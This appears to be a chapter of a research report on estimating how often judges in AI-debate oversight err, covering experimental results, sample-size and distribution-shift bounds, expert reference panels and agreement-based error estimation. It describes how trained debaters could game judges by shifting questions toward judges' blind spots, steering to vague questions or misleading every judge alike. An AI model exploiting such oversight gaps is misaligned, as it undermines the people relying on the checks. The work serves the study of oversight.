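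Accuracy rose more when the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. They gave only 28% of their verdicts with at least 85% confidence, but 75% of those were right.

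Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts verified the statements. A few faulty items would hardly change their findings at accuracies near 60%, but they would invalidate a test of the laboratory's bound, because two faulty items in a hundred could account for the entire 2%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had a better answer key because they used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was large for judges with mainstream views, but for the sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance. When judges began with the right answer and a single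 adviser argued against it, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end.

| Study | What the judges lacked | Right with a single adviser | Right with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise on contested health claims | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of obscure science and technology | 48.8% | 57.6% |

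These studies tested whether debate beats a single adviser, but the laboratory needs to know how often its judges are wrong. The lowest error rate in the table is 12%, six times the laboratory's assumed bound of 2%. The results neither refute nor support that assumption, because judges in these studies ruled on the whole question, while the laboratory's judges rule on the small question left at the end of a debate. The laboratory therefore has to test its own judges on those final questions.

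The test should also record how judges go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives guarantees for a person who checks a model's claims over several rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application. For example, a judge might correctly confirm that the control pupils in a trial also signed up for tutoring, and so accept the trial, even though it is unsound because half of them later dropped out. Another judge might misread the plan and confirm something false. More careful judges would avoid the second error, but preventing the first requires a different final question.

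### A test that judges passed too easily

A group at New York University tried to create a much larger gap in expertise and gave up, as *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* recounts. They asked people who couldn't program to decide which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce. Either a model argued for each output, or a single model argued for one chosen at random. If non-programmers could find the right answer this way, it would be some evidence that experts could supervise systems that understand things no human does.

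In the first pilot, five judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and in all 10 consultancies. After the group switched to harder code and a different model, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. With so few trials, the comparison between the two formats means little. The problem was that lying advisers almost never fooled the judges. When a judge asked one adviser to justify a wrong answer about a function that counts sentences beginning with "I", the adviser fell back on talking about metaphor. Some judges also worked through the easier code step by step and found the answer themselves.

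The group could not fix this by adjusting the difficulty. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions it was more willing to argue for wrong answers, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. A valid test needed questions too hard for the judge but easy enough for the honest debater, and a model willing and able to lie well, which the group did not have. The group concluded that the setting was invalid and did not count the result against debate.

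The same thing could happen to the laboratory without anyone noticing, because it would look like success. If its judges make no mistakes, that may be because the debaters on the wrong side argued badly. Before trusting a good score, the laboratory should confirm that a dishonest adviser fools the judges on at least some test questions, or deliberately bias some debates in favour of the wrong side.

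### Models as stand-ins for people

Testing people is slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, and a laboratory with the same budget constraints will be tempted to test models and apply the results to its human judges. This works only if the models make the same mistakes as people, so a model that is more accurate than people is no better a stand-in than one that is less accurate.

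So far, model judges have been less accurate than people in some experiments and more accurate in others. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges with debate were right 76% of the time, while people were right 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues gave models personas that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of human judges. These models were right 78.5% of the time, while people were right 70.1% of the time. A developer who used the persona models to estimate the human error rate would have put it at 21.5% when it was about 30%.

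Models can also respond differently to the same protocol. In the study by Carro and colleagues, most of the larger models were right at least 84% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79% (a change that could be chance), and lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold false beliefs, to imitate people who do. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% after it, whereas among people debate corrected far more beliefs than it corrupted. The instructions may partly explain this difference, since the researchers told the model both to answer from a given viewpoint and to revise that viewpoint if the arguments were strong enough.

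A correlation between a model judge's scores and people's scores is not enough to show that the model is a suitable stand-in for people. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, a model judge's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with one another. Yet the model judge rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, and this exaggerated spread helped to produce the strong correlation. Agreement between several model judges is not enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of model judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and made many of the same errors.

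A model judge can't supply the missing correct answers either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The paper recommends calibrating each pairing of judge and model against ground truth, which requires the answers the developer hoped to do without.

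Using models as test subjects is much easier to justify when they will also be the judges in training. The relevant ε is then the model's error rate, which the developer can measure on thousands of questions. Elasky and colleagues measured it for five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. It did not improve them in the other two, where the critic had no advantage over the judge and the judge checked less itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. In an earlier experiment with smaller models, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit from debate.

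Elasky and colleagues propose that developers test for this edge, and for whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before relying on debate. They concede that this is a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The laboratory could examine transcripts to see whether a judge verifies claims about research plans, but it would again need plans with known flaws to find out whether the critic has an edge.

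### How many questions a pass requires

Suppose the laboratory has found suitable questions and drawn them at random from the natural distribution. If judges err at rate ε, the probability that they make no mistakes on n independent questions is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With ε at 2% and n at 149, this is about 4.9%. Judges who err at least 2% of the time would produce a clean record in fewer than 1 in 20 such tests, so after a clean record the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. The 95% describes how often the procedure avoids passing judges who are too error-prone, not the probability that these particular judges meet the bound. The number of questions needed is roughly 3/ε, or 150 here.

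Good judges will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. If their true error rate is 1%, well below the bound, they will make at least one mistake on 149 questions about 78% of the time. The laboratory can allow a few mistakes if it asks more questions.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed for a 2% bound at 95% confidence | Chance that judges with a 1% error rate pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
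| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 3 | 386 | 46% |

The laboratory must choose a row before it starts. Suppose it allows no errors but draws a new batch of 149 questions each time the judges fail. Judges with a true error rate of 2% would then have a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the laboratory could no longer claim 95% confidence.

The questions must also be independent. A judge who has misunderstood a plan may get every question about it wrong, so if the laboratory draws all 149 questions from 15 plans to save work, in the worst case it has only 15 independent observations. Fifteen observations without an error support an upper bound of 18% on the error rate. The laboratory should also test whatever will deliver the verdict in training. If that is a panel of eleven, the test requires 149 correct panel verdicts, which take 1,639 individual verdicts to produce.

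### When debaters change the mix of questions

A pass applies only to the distribution of questions the laboratory drew from, and training changes that distribution. The more common any one question becomes, the more the error rate can rise.

Let μ(x) be the probability of question x under the natural distribution, ν(x) its probability under the induced distribution, and e(x) the probability that judges get x wrong. Let R be the largest value of ν(x)/μ(x) over all questions. The error rate under the induced distribution is then

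$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x \frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\mu(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; R\sum_x \mu(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; R\,\varepsilon .$$

The first step multiplies and divides by μ(x). The next replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can only increase the sum. The remaining sum is the natural error rate, which is at most ε. So if no question becomes more than R times as common, the error rate can grow at most R-fold.

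Errors can reach this limit. Suppose judges are always wrong on questions about one obscure kind of statistical adjustment, which make up 1% of natural questions, and always right on everything else. Their natural error rate is 1%, so the laboratory's 2% assumption is true. A test of 149 questions would include none about the adjustment 22% of the time, and the judges would then get a perfect score. Suppose also that the debaters discover during training that these questions win arguments, and that 40% of final questions are about the adjustment as a result. Each of these questions is then 40 times as common as before, and the error rate rises from 1% to 40%, which is the full 40-fold increase that the bound allows.

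The laboratory would know only that a test supported a bound of 2%, not that the natural rate was 1%. With R at 40, a 2% bound guarantees only that the error rate after the shift is at most 80%. To guarantee 2% after such a shift, the laboratory would need a natural error rate of at most 0.05%, and its judges would have to answer about 6,000 natural questions without a mistake to support that figure.

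The bound is too pessimistic when errors are more spread out. In the earlier example, questions about large control groups rose from 1 in 200 to 3 in 10, so R was 60, and the panels of eleven had a natural error rate of about 1.6%. The bound allows an error rate of up to about 97% after training, but the actual rate was about 28%, because most of the panels' natural errors came from ordinary questions, which had not become more common.

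In practice the laboratory will struggle to estimate R. If its natural sample contains no question about the obscure adjustment, it can't tell whether such questions make up 1% of the natural mix or 0.01%, so R could be 40 or 4,000. Debaters may also come up with questions that would never arise naturally. For these questions, μ(x) is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

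One remedy is to divide the questions into kinds and test each kind separately. The laboratory can then recalculate the overall error rate whenever the mix changes, without needing R. This works as long as the error rate within each kind stays the same. Suppose all questions about statistical adjustment count as one kind, and the judges fail only on an obscure subset of them. Debaters can then raise the error rate by shifting towards that subset, and the recalculation will miss the increase because the kind's share of the questions hasn't changed.

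The laboratory could instead sample the final questions that its trained debaters produce and have statisticians answer those. This gives an error rate for the right distribution, until further training changes that distribution again. The derivation also assumes that e(x) stays the same, but judges may do worse on a familiar question when a more persuasive debater presents it. If we count everything the judge reads as part of the question, each new line of persuasion creates questions that the earlier test didn't cover. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases, not worst cases, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not seek out claims that judges assess poorly.

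### Questions that nobody can mark

Even when experimenters sample from the final questions that trained debaters produce, they have to leave out those whose answers nobody can find. In the transfer bound, μ(x) is again zero for these questions.

Questions without known answers may also be systematically harder to judge. A question has a known answer because someone found a way to settle it, by running the program, reading the story or waiting for the trial's results. Whatever made it possible to settle may also make it easy to judge. For example, a single quotation can end a dispute about what happens in a story, and a judge will recognise it. No comparable evidence exists on whether an AI model that passes a safety test will behave well once in use. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a general difficulty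 in checking oversight methods, because people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that need such methods. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* acknowledges a related weakness in its own trial. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect trained for the task, but oversight will matter most on tasks unlike those in training.

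The laboratory could plant known flaws in real plans, much as physicists inject artificial signals into their detectors. This makes the test material realistic, but the staff can only plant flaws they have thought of. Judges who have read the same textbooks as the staff will probably find those flaws more easily than flaws nobody has thought of yet.

The laboratory can partly test whether it may extrapolate from judges' error rates on known-answer questions to questions that nobody has settled. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether an oversight method holds up as problems get harder. The laboratory could group its known-answer questions by whether statisticians needed an hour, a day or a month to settle them, and see whether the error rates for an hour and a day predict the rate for a month. Suppose judges err on 1% of the hour-long questions, 2% of the day-long ones and 9% of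 the month-long ones. The laboratory would then have no grounds for assuming a 2% error rate on unsettled questions. A steady 1% across all three groups would be some evidence for extrapolating. But more time would not answer the question about the safety test, so that question does not belong at the far end of this scale, and a flat trend is weak evidence about how judges would do on it.

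## Build better reference answers with more time, expertise and people

Many of the questions that a hidden-answer test must leave out lack an answer only because nobody has paid for one. The laboratory can pay statisticians to answer a sample of its final questions, then compare the judges' verdicts with the statisticians' answers. Irving had this in mind when he replied to Wei Dai under the UK AISI post that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes get more accurate answers.

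The statisticians' answers are reference answers, the best available to compare with a judge's. They may be wrong, and what the laboratory can conclude depends on how often they are.

### Answer the same questions at rising cost

The laboratory should again sample from the final questions that its fully trained debaters produce. If the statisticians chose questions that looked answerable, the result would apply to a different mix of questions from the one the debaters produce.

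Suppose the laboratory draws 600 questions on which it already has verdicts. A statistician spends an hour on each. For a random 200 of the 600, a different statistician reads the full plan and spends a day on each question. For a random 50 of those 200, a panel of three shares a month's work on each question. None of these reviewers sees the judges' verdicts or the answers from shorter reviews, because people who know an earlier answer tend to give answers closer to it.

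The laboratory then counts how often answers change from one level to the next. For example, the hour-long answers might differ from the judges' verdicts on 8% of questions, the day-long answers from the hour-long ones on 4%, and the month-long answers from the day-long ones on 2%. If the changes kept halving, all further work would alter at most 2% of answers, since 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%. But with only 50 month-long answers, 2% is a single question, and the true rate of change at that level could be as high as 11%.

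If the rate of change stayed at 8% throughout, the laboratory would know it had no reliable reference, because when two levels give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If the answers settled, that would be weaker evidence that they were reliable, since statisticians with the same training may share a misconception that another month of work would not remove. Physicists refined thermometers through a similar series of corrections, but they could also check them against physical theory.

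### What disagreement shows

On a yes-or-no question with one right answer, the judges and the reference disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Let J be the share of questions that the judges get wrong, R the share that the reference gets wrong, and S the share that both get wrong, which is their shared error. The judges alone are wrong on J − S of the questions, and the reference alone is wrong on R − S. The rate of disagreement D is therefore

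$$D=(J-S)+(R-S)=J+R-2S .$$

The laboratory observes only D, the rate at which the judges and the reference disagree. Suppose D is 5% and the laboratory has good reason to put R, the reference's error rate, at 10%. The shared error can't exceed 10%, because it is part of the reference's error. It also can't be less than 5%, because then the reference alone would be wrong on more than 5% of questions, and the judges would disagree with it on all of them. The judges' error rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

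| Only the judges wrong | Only the reference wrong | Both wrong | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 0% | 10% | 15% |

Every row produces 5% disagreement. A developer who reported that figure as the judges' error rate would be choosing the most favourable row.

In general, J is at least the difference between D and R and at most D + R, and these limits also hold for questions with more than two possible answers. If the judges never disagree with the reference, J equals R. If R is unknown, the data give no useful upper limit on J, because the judges and the reference could agree on 95% of questions and both be wrong on every one of those.

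We can't remove the uncertainty in this example by assuming that the judges and the reference make mistakes independently, because they disagree too rarely. With R at 10%, independent errors would produce at least 10% disagreement, whatever the judges' error rate. The actual disagreement is only 5%, so the judges must share at least half of the reference's mistakes.

To guarantee its 2% bound in this way, the laboratory needs D and R to add up to no more than 2%, for example 1% each. Showing with 95% confidence that D is below 1% takes 299 questions with no disagreements. At a month's work per question, one statistician would need almost 25 years.

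The laboratory would still have to justify the 1% for R. It could compare the panel with an even better one, but that panel's error rate would also be unknown, so the laboratory eventually has to assume a figure. The exercise can still be worthwhile because it is easier to defend the claim that three statisticians with a month and the full plan err on at most 1% of questions about control groups than the claim that judges who haven't read the plan err on at most 2%.

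### How medicine evaluates tests without a perfect reference

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test for a disease that no existing test detects perfectly. As *Addressing the need for economic modelling* points out, an imperfect reference can make a correct diagnosis count as a mistake. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on how researchers handle this. If they know how accurate the reference is, they can correct for its errors algebraically. One of the seven correction methods in the review gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure, like the range from 5% to 15% above. More often researchers don't know how accurate the reference is, so they combine several imperfect sources of evidence or fit statistical models to the pattern of agreement among several tests.

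In diagnostic research, an **expert panel** decides whether each patient has the disease after looking at all the available information. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 had only two members and none had more than nine. Bertens and colleagues think three or fewer members is low, given that researchers convene panels for difficult diagnoses.

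Panel members who meet can correct one another's mistakes or spread them, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns about the influence of "strong personalities". The laboratory's statisticians should write down their answers before they meet, and the laboratory should keep the answers from before and after the meeting. It can also give the panel some of the same questions months later, without showing it the earlier answers, to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Only 27 of the 81 studies reported on reproducibility.

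Anyone assessing another developer's reference answers needs to know who sat on the panel, what its members saw and how they settled disagreements. In the review, 83% of the studies left out key information of this kind. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for expert panels, because existing guidelines did not cover such panels adequately.

A panel can also be influenced by the test it is supposed to check. Researchers call this incorporation bias, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. Suppose a panel working alone would disagree with the laboratory's judges on 6% of questions. If the panel sees the judges' verdicts and gives way in half of those cases, disagreement falls to 3% although the judges are no better. *Bladder pain syndrome*, a study protocol, avoids the problem by keeping the tests under evaluation out of the diagnosis. Bertens and colleagues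 had information on what the panel could see in 53 studies. In 23 of them, the panel was not shown the result of the test under evaluation, and in 21 it was shown everything.

Withholding information can keep the panel from reaching the right answer. A debate transcript, for example, might point to a flaw on page 48 that the statisticians would otherwise miss. In two of the studies, the panel decided once without the test result and again with it. The laboratory could likewise have its statisticians answer from the plan alone, then read the debate and answer again. If many of them change their minds, the laboratory should look at why, since the debaters may have shown them real evidence or misled them in the same way they misled the judges.

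A panel can share the judges' errors even if it never sees their verdicts. Bilika and colleagues tested criteria for nociplastic pain (chronic pain that neither tissue nor nerve damage explains) against experts' classifications. Both the criteria and the experts relied on signs such as widespread pain and heightened sensitivity. In their *Reply to Schouten et al.*, the researchers concede that this overlap may have inflated the agreement, although the experts had classified the cases before the criteria were published. The laboratory would have the same problem if its statisticians and judges had learned about control groups from the same textbook. It could recruit some panel members from another field, such as epidemiology, where people learn about volunteers and control groups from different examples.

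**Composite standards.** Researchers can also fix a rule in advance that combines several tests, such as blood and sputum cultures for one type of pneumonia. The rule is transparent and treats every patient alike, but it can use only a few kinds of evidence. Its errors also depend on how it combines the tests. Suppose the laboratory uses three independent checks for flaws in a plan, each of which flags 80% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones. If one positive check is enough, the rule flags 99% of flawed plans but also 14% of sound ones. If all three must be positive, it flags almost no sound plans but misses about half of the flawed ones.

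**Follow-up.** Sometimes the truth emerges later. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on apps that tell people how urgently they need care, recommends that a panel judge the advice once it knows how the illness developed. This works only if researchers also follow the people the app told not to worry. None of the studies in the reviews it examined had investigated all participants, or even a random sample of those given low priority. The laboratory would make the same mistake if it followed up only the plans that its system approves. It may learn that its judges missed a flaw if half of the control pupils drop out of an approved trial, but it would not learn that the system had rejected a sound plan, because nobody would run that trial. To find such errors, the laboratory could fund a few rejected plans chosen at random, provided they are safe.

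### Why reviewing only the disagreements understates error

The laboratory may want to save money by having its panel review only the questions on which the judges and a cheaper reference disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

Suppose that on 1,000 questions the judges make 60 mistakes and the reviewers make 50 in their hour-long reviews, with both making the same mistake on 40 questions. They disagree on 30 questions, 20 where only the judges are wrong and 10 where only the reviewer is. The panel settles all 30 correctly and finds 20 mistakes by the judges. The laboratory therefore reports an error rate of 2%, exactly its assumed bound. The true rate is 6%, because the judges' other 40 mistakes are among the 970 agreements, which nobody examined.

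The laboratory can correct for this by also sending the panel a random tenth of the agreements. It would expect to find about 4 shared mistakes among those 97 questions, which implies about 40 among all the agreements and brings the estimate to 6%. Because the sample is small, the estimate could range from roughly 3% to 12%, but even the lower end is above 2%. The correction also depends on the panel being right, since it can't reveal a mistake that the panel shares with the judges and the reviewer.

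*Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of patients who had fainted, used a more careful version of this shortcut. The researchers accepted a diagnosis as correct if the treating doctor's diagnosis, a research doctor's diagnosis and the diagnosis after a year of follow-up all agreed with high certainty. Three outside specialists reviewed the remaining cases and met to discuss any they disagreed on. A year of follow-up makes a shared mistake less likely than a second opinion on the same day would. But the specialists never saw the accepted cases, so the researchers could not measure how many of those diagnoses were wrong.

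### Questions with more than one defensible answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating tasks where, unlike in the cases so far, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Developers usually check a model judge against a gold label, a single official rating that combines several people's ratings. But one person may find two ratings reasonable, because the instructions are vague or the context is missing, and still have to pick one.

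Suppose the final question is whether one school year is long enough to show that tutoring works. The answer depends on whether "works" means better results next summer or a lasting benefit. If the laboratory asks a large panel of statisticians to choose yes or no and 60% choose yes, two very different panels could have produced that result.

| | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Choose yes when forced | Would accept no |
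|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided panel | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Panel that finds the question vague | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

In the second panel, people who accept both answers choose yes half the time. The gold label is yes in both cases, so a judge who says no is marked wrong, although 80% of the second panel would accept no. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot identify which answers people find acceptable unless they are told how to choose when several answers are acceptable. Without that instruction, infinitely many patterns of acceptance fit the same choices, and a larger panel would not help.

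Questions with two defensible answers can make the laboratory's judges look worse than they are. If 10% of the final questions are of this kind, and the judges and the panel each pick one of the two answers at random, they will disagree on 5% of all questions even if neither makes a mistake. The laboratory would conclude that its judges had failed to meet the 2% bound.

Forced choices can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model judge. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a model by its agreement with people's forced choices could give performance up to 31% worse than selecting it by its agreement with all the ratings people would accept. The models differed greatly in how they dealt with vagueness. When a model chose the negative rating for a summary's fluency, the chance that it would also accept the positive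 one ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. The researchers had no comparable data from people, so they tried a range of assumed values based on what they had measured in models. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how large the problem could be under plausible assumptions, rather than its usual size.

They recommend adding an option such as "maybe", with instructions on when to use it, or asking people to mark every rating they find reasonable. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such pairs of ratings worked almost as well as complete data.

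A debate needs a winner, however, so the laboratory would have to decide what happens when both answers are defensible. Letting Bob win would give him a reason to steer every debate towards vague questions, and rewarding neither debater would give the same reason to whichever one is losing. The laboratory could reduce the problem by requiring debaters to define the terms of a final question before the judges see it, and should record how often vague questions still come up as training continues.

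### Defining the right answer as the result of reflection

Some questions can't be settled by clearer wording, such as whether the knowledge a trial would yield is worth the risk to its participants. The laboratory could define the right answer to these as the one its judges would reach after ideal reflection, with unlimited time, all the relevant facts and every serious argument. Philosophers have proposed similar definitions. In 1878 Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion on which all investigators would eventually agree, and in 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react.

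A judge is then mistaken when her quick verdict differs from the one she would reach on reflection. Accuracy therefore depends on whether reflection leads to convergence, which the laboratory can partly study by testing whether answers stop changing as people reflect for longer, and whether people who begin with different views reach the same answer. It could give 100 questions about acceptable risk to two panels with opposing initial views, keep the panels apart, and present the arguments to each in a different order. Suppose the panels disagree on 30 questions after a day, 12 after a week and 11 after a month. Further reflection seems unlikely to settle the last 11, so the laboratory would have to decide whose view counts on those. It could use the panels' shared answers to the other 89 as a provisional standard against which to compare its judges.

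People can also converge on an error. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether after long thought, and educated people in many societies once agreed that slavery was acceptable. A defender of the definition can reply that neither group had reflected under ideal conditions, since the physicists lacked the decisive experiment and the people who accepted slavery ignored those it harmed. This is fair, but it means that agreement among actual people is only weak evidence of what they would conclude after ideal reflection. The defender also has to say in advance what counts as enough reflection, because researchers can't test the definition in the laboratory if the only sign of bad reflection is a wrong answer.

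How much this matters depends on the question. People who believe that acceptable risk is ultimately a matter of considered human judgement may think there is nothing further for the two panels to be wrong about. Those who believe that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks will still want to know whether the panels are right, which convergence can't establish. Both groups should reject the definition as a substitute for accuracy when the question is whether an AI model that passes a safety test will behave well in use, because the model could cause harm even if every expert, after a month of reflection, agrees that it won't.

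## Estimate error from agreement and consistency among judges

A reference answer can take a statistician a month to produce, so the laboratory would save most of its budget if it could estimate its judges' error rate without reference answers. Statisticians have been able to do this since the 1970s. When several judges answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently, statisticians can calculate each judge's accuracy from the rates at which the judges agree.

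Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied the idea to patient records, where observers may disagree and nobody knows who is right. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority's. It estimates from that guess how often each observer errs, uses those error rates to weight each observer's answers and revise the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this latent-class estimation because each case belongs to a class, such as ill or healthy, that nobody observes directly.

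### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges answer many yes-or-no questions. Each is equally prone to error whether the right answer is yes or no, and a mistake by one judge does not make a mistake by another more likely. Let $a_i$ be the share of questions that judge i gets right. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A_{ij}=a_i a_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j).$$

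Let $c_i=2a_i-1$ measure a judge's edge over tossing a coin, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. The formula then becomes

$$2A_{ij}-1=c_i c_j .$$

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except the first judge's edge:

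$$c_1^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}=0.64 .$$

The first judge's edge is therefore 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The laboratory can then find the other two judges' accuracies, still without marking any answers, by dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8. This gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4, so those judges are right 80% and 70% of the time.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Judges who are nearly always wrong agree with one another as often as judges who are nearly always right, so the laboratory has to assume that its judges do better than chance.

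Two judges are not enough for this calculation, because they give one rate of agreement and there are two accuracies to find. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two are enough if they judge two populations, even when each medical test has separate rates of missed illness and false alarms. In a single population, the results of two tests give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: four error rates and the share of people who are ill. A second population adds three proportions and, if the tests' error rates are the same there, only one unknown, its own share of ill people. The six unknowns can then be estimated from the six proportions, as long as the illness is more common in one population than in the other.

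Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the same tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but a group made up entirely of patients with the disease can't confirm the estimates for false alarms. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests, and nobody would have known that the assumption did little harm without the culture results.

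The laboratory could use plans by experienced researchers and plans by students as its two populations, since students' plans probably contain more flaws. But students' flaws are probably also easier to spot, and if so, the judges' error rates would differ between the two populations.

### When every judge is misled in the same way

Suppose a misleading feature reverses every judge's answer on 20% of the questions. For example, the debaters may have found a way of describing control groups that makes sound ones look unsound and vice versa. Because all the judges switch together, any two judges still agree on the same questions as before. The rates of agreement therefore remain 74%, 66% and 62%, and the method returns the same accuracies.

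| | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90% | 74% |
| Second judge | 80% | 68% |
| Third judge | 70% | 62% |

The first judge is right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the misleading ones, so the judge's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The laboratory has instead estimated how often each judge gives the answer that appears correct. More questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. The laboratory would also find nothing unusual in the combined pattern of all three judges' verdicts, because the method's assumptions hold exactly for the apparent answers.

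A much smaller shared error is enough to invalidate the laboratory's bound. When three judges are all accurate, the method's estimate of a judge's error rate is close to the share of questions on which the other two outvote her. Suppose each judge is outvoted on 2% of questions, and all three share the misconception about large control groups, which leads them to the same wrong answer on another 3%. The method would estimate an error rate of about 2%, but the true rate would be about 5%.

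Errors that only some judges share distort the estimates differently. Suppose the first two judges learned statistics from the same textbook and so agree on 80% of questions instead of 74%, while their accuracies are still 90% and 80%. The method now estimates the three judges' accuracies as 95%, 84% and 68%. It overrates the two judges who share mistakes and underrates the third.

The laboratory can detect this second problem by adding judges. Four judges have six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the agreement rates must satisfy extra conditions. For example, when the products are calculated from the agreement rates, $c_1c_2$ times $c_3c_4$ must equal $c_1c_3$ times $c_2c_4$. If they differ, some judges probably share errors that the others do not make. An error shared by all the judges would still pass this check, however many judges there were.

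### How often judges make the same mistakes

Whether the independence assumption is roughly true is an empirical question, and researchers have recently studied it for panels of AI models. They need right answers to do so, because they have to see who was wrong on what. They then calculate ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. A panel of n judges carries about as much information as

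$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As n grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.4 even a thousand judges are worth only about 2.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A developer who assumed the models were independent and trained only on their unanimous verdicts would therefore have greatly underestimated the errors in the training data.

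Stronger models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies. On a standard set of comparisons between two answers, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges who are each wrong on 8% of questions are wrong together on nearly 5%, so most of one judge's mistakes are also the other's. An older panel of five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways, was much less accurate and had an error correlation of only 0.21.

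Using models from different companies does not always make a panel's judges less correlated. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined two companies, and Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. However, *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check product data for online shops, found a lower correlation between judges from different families (0.34) than between judges from the same family (0.53).

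| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
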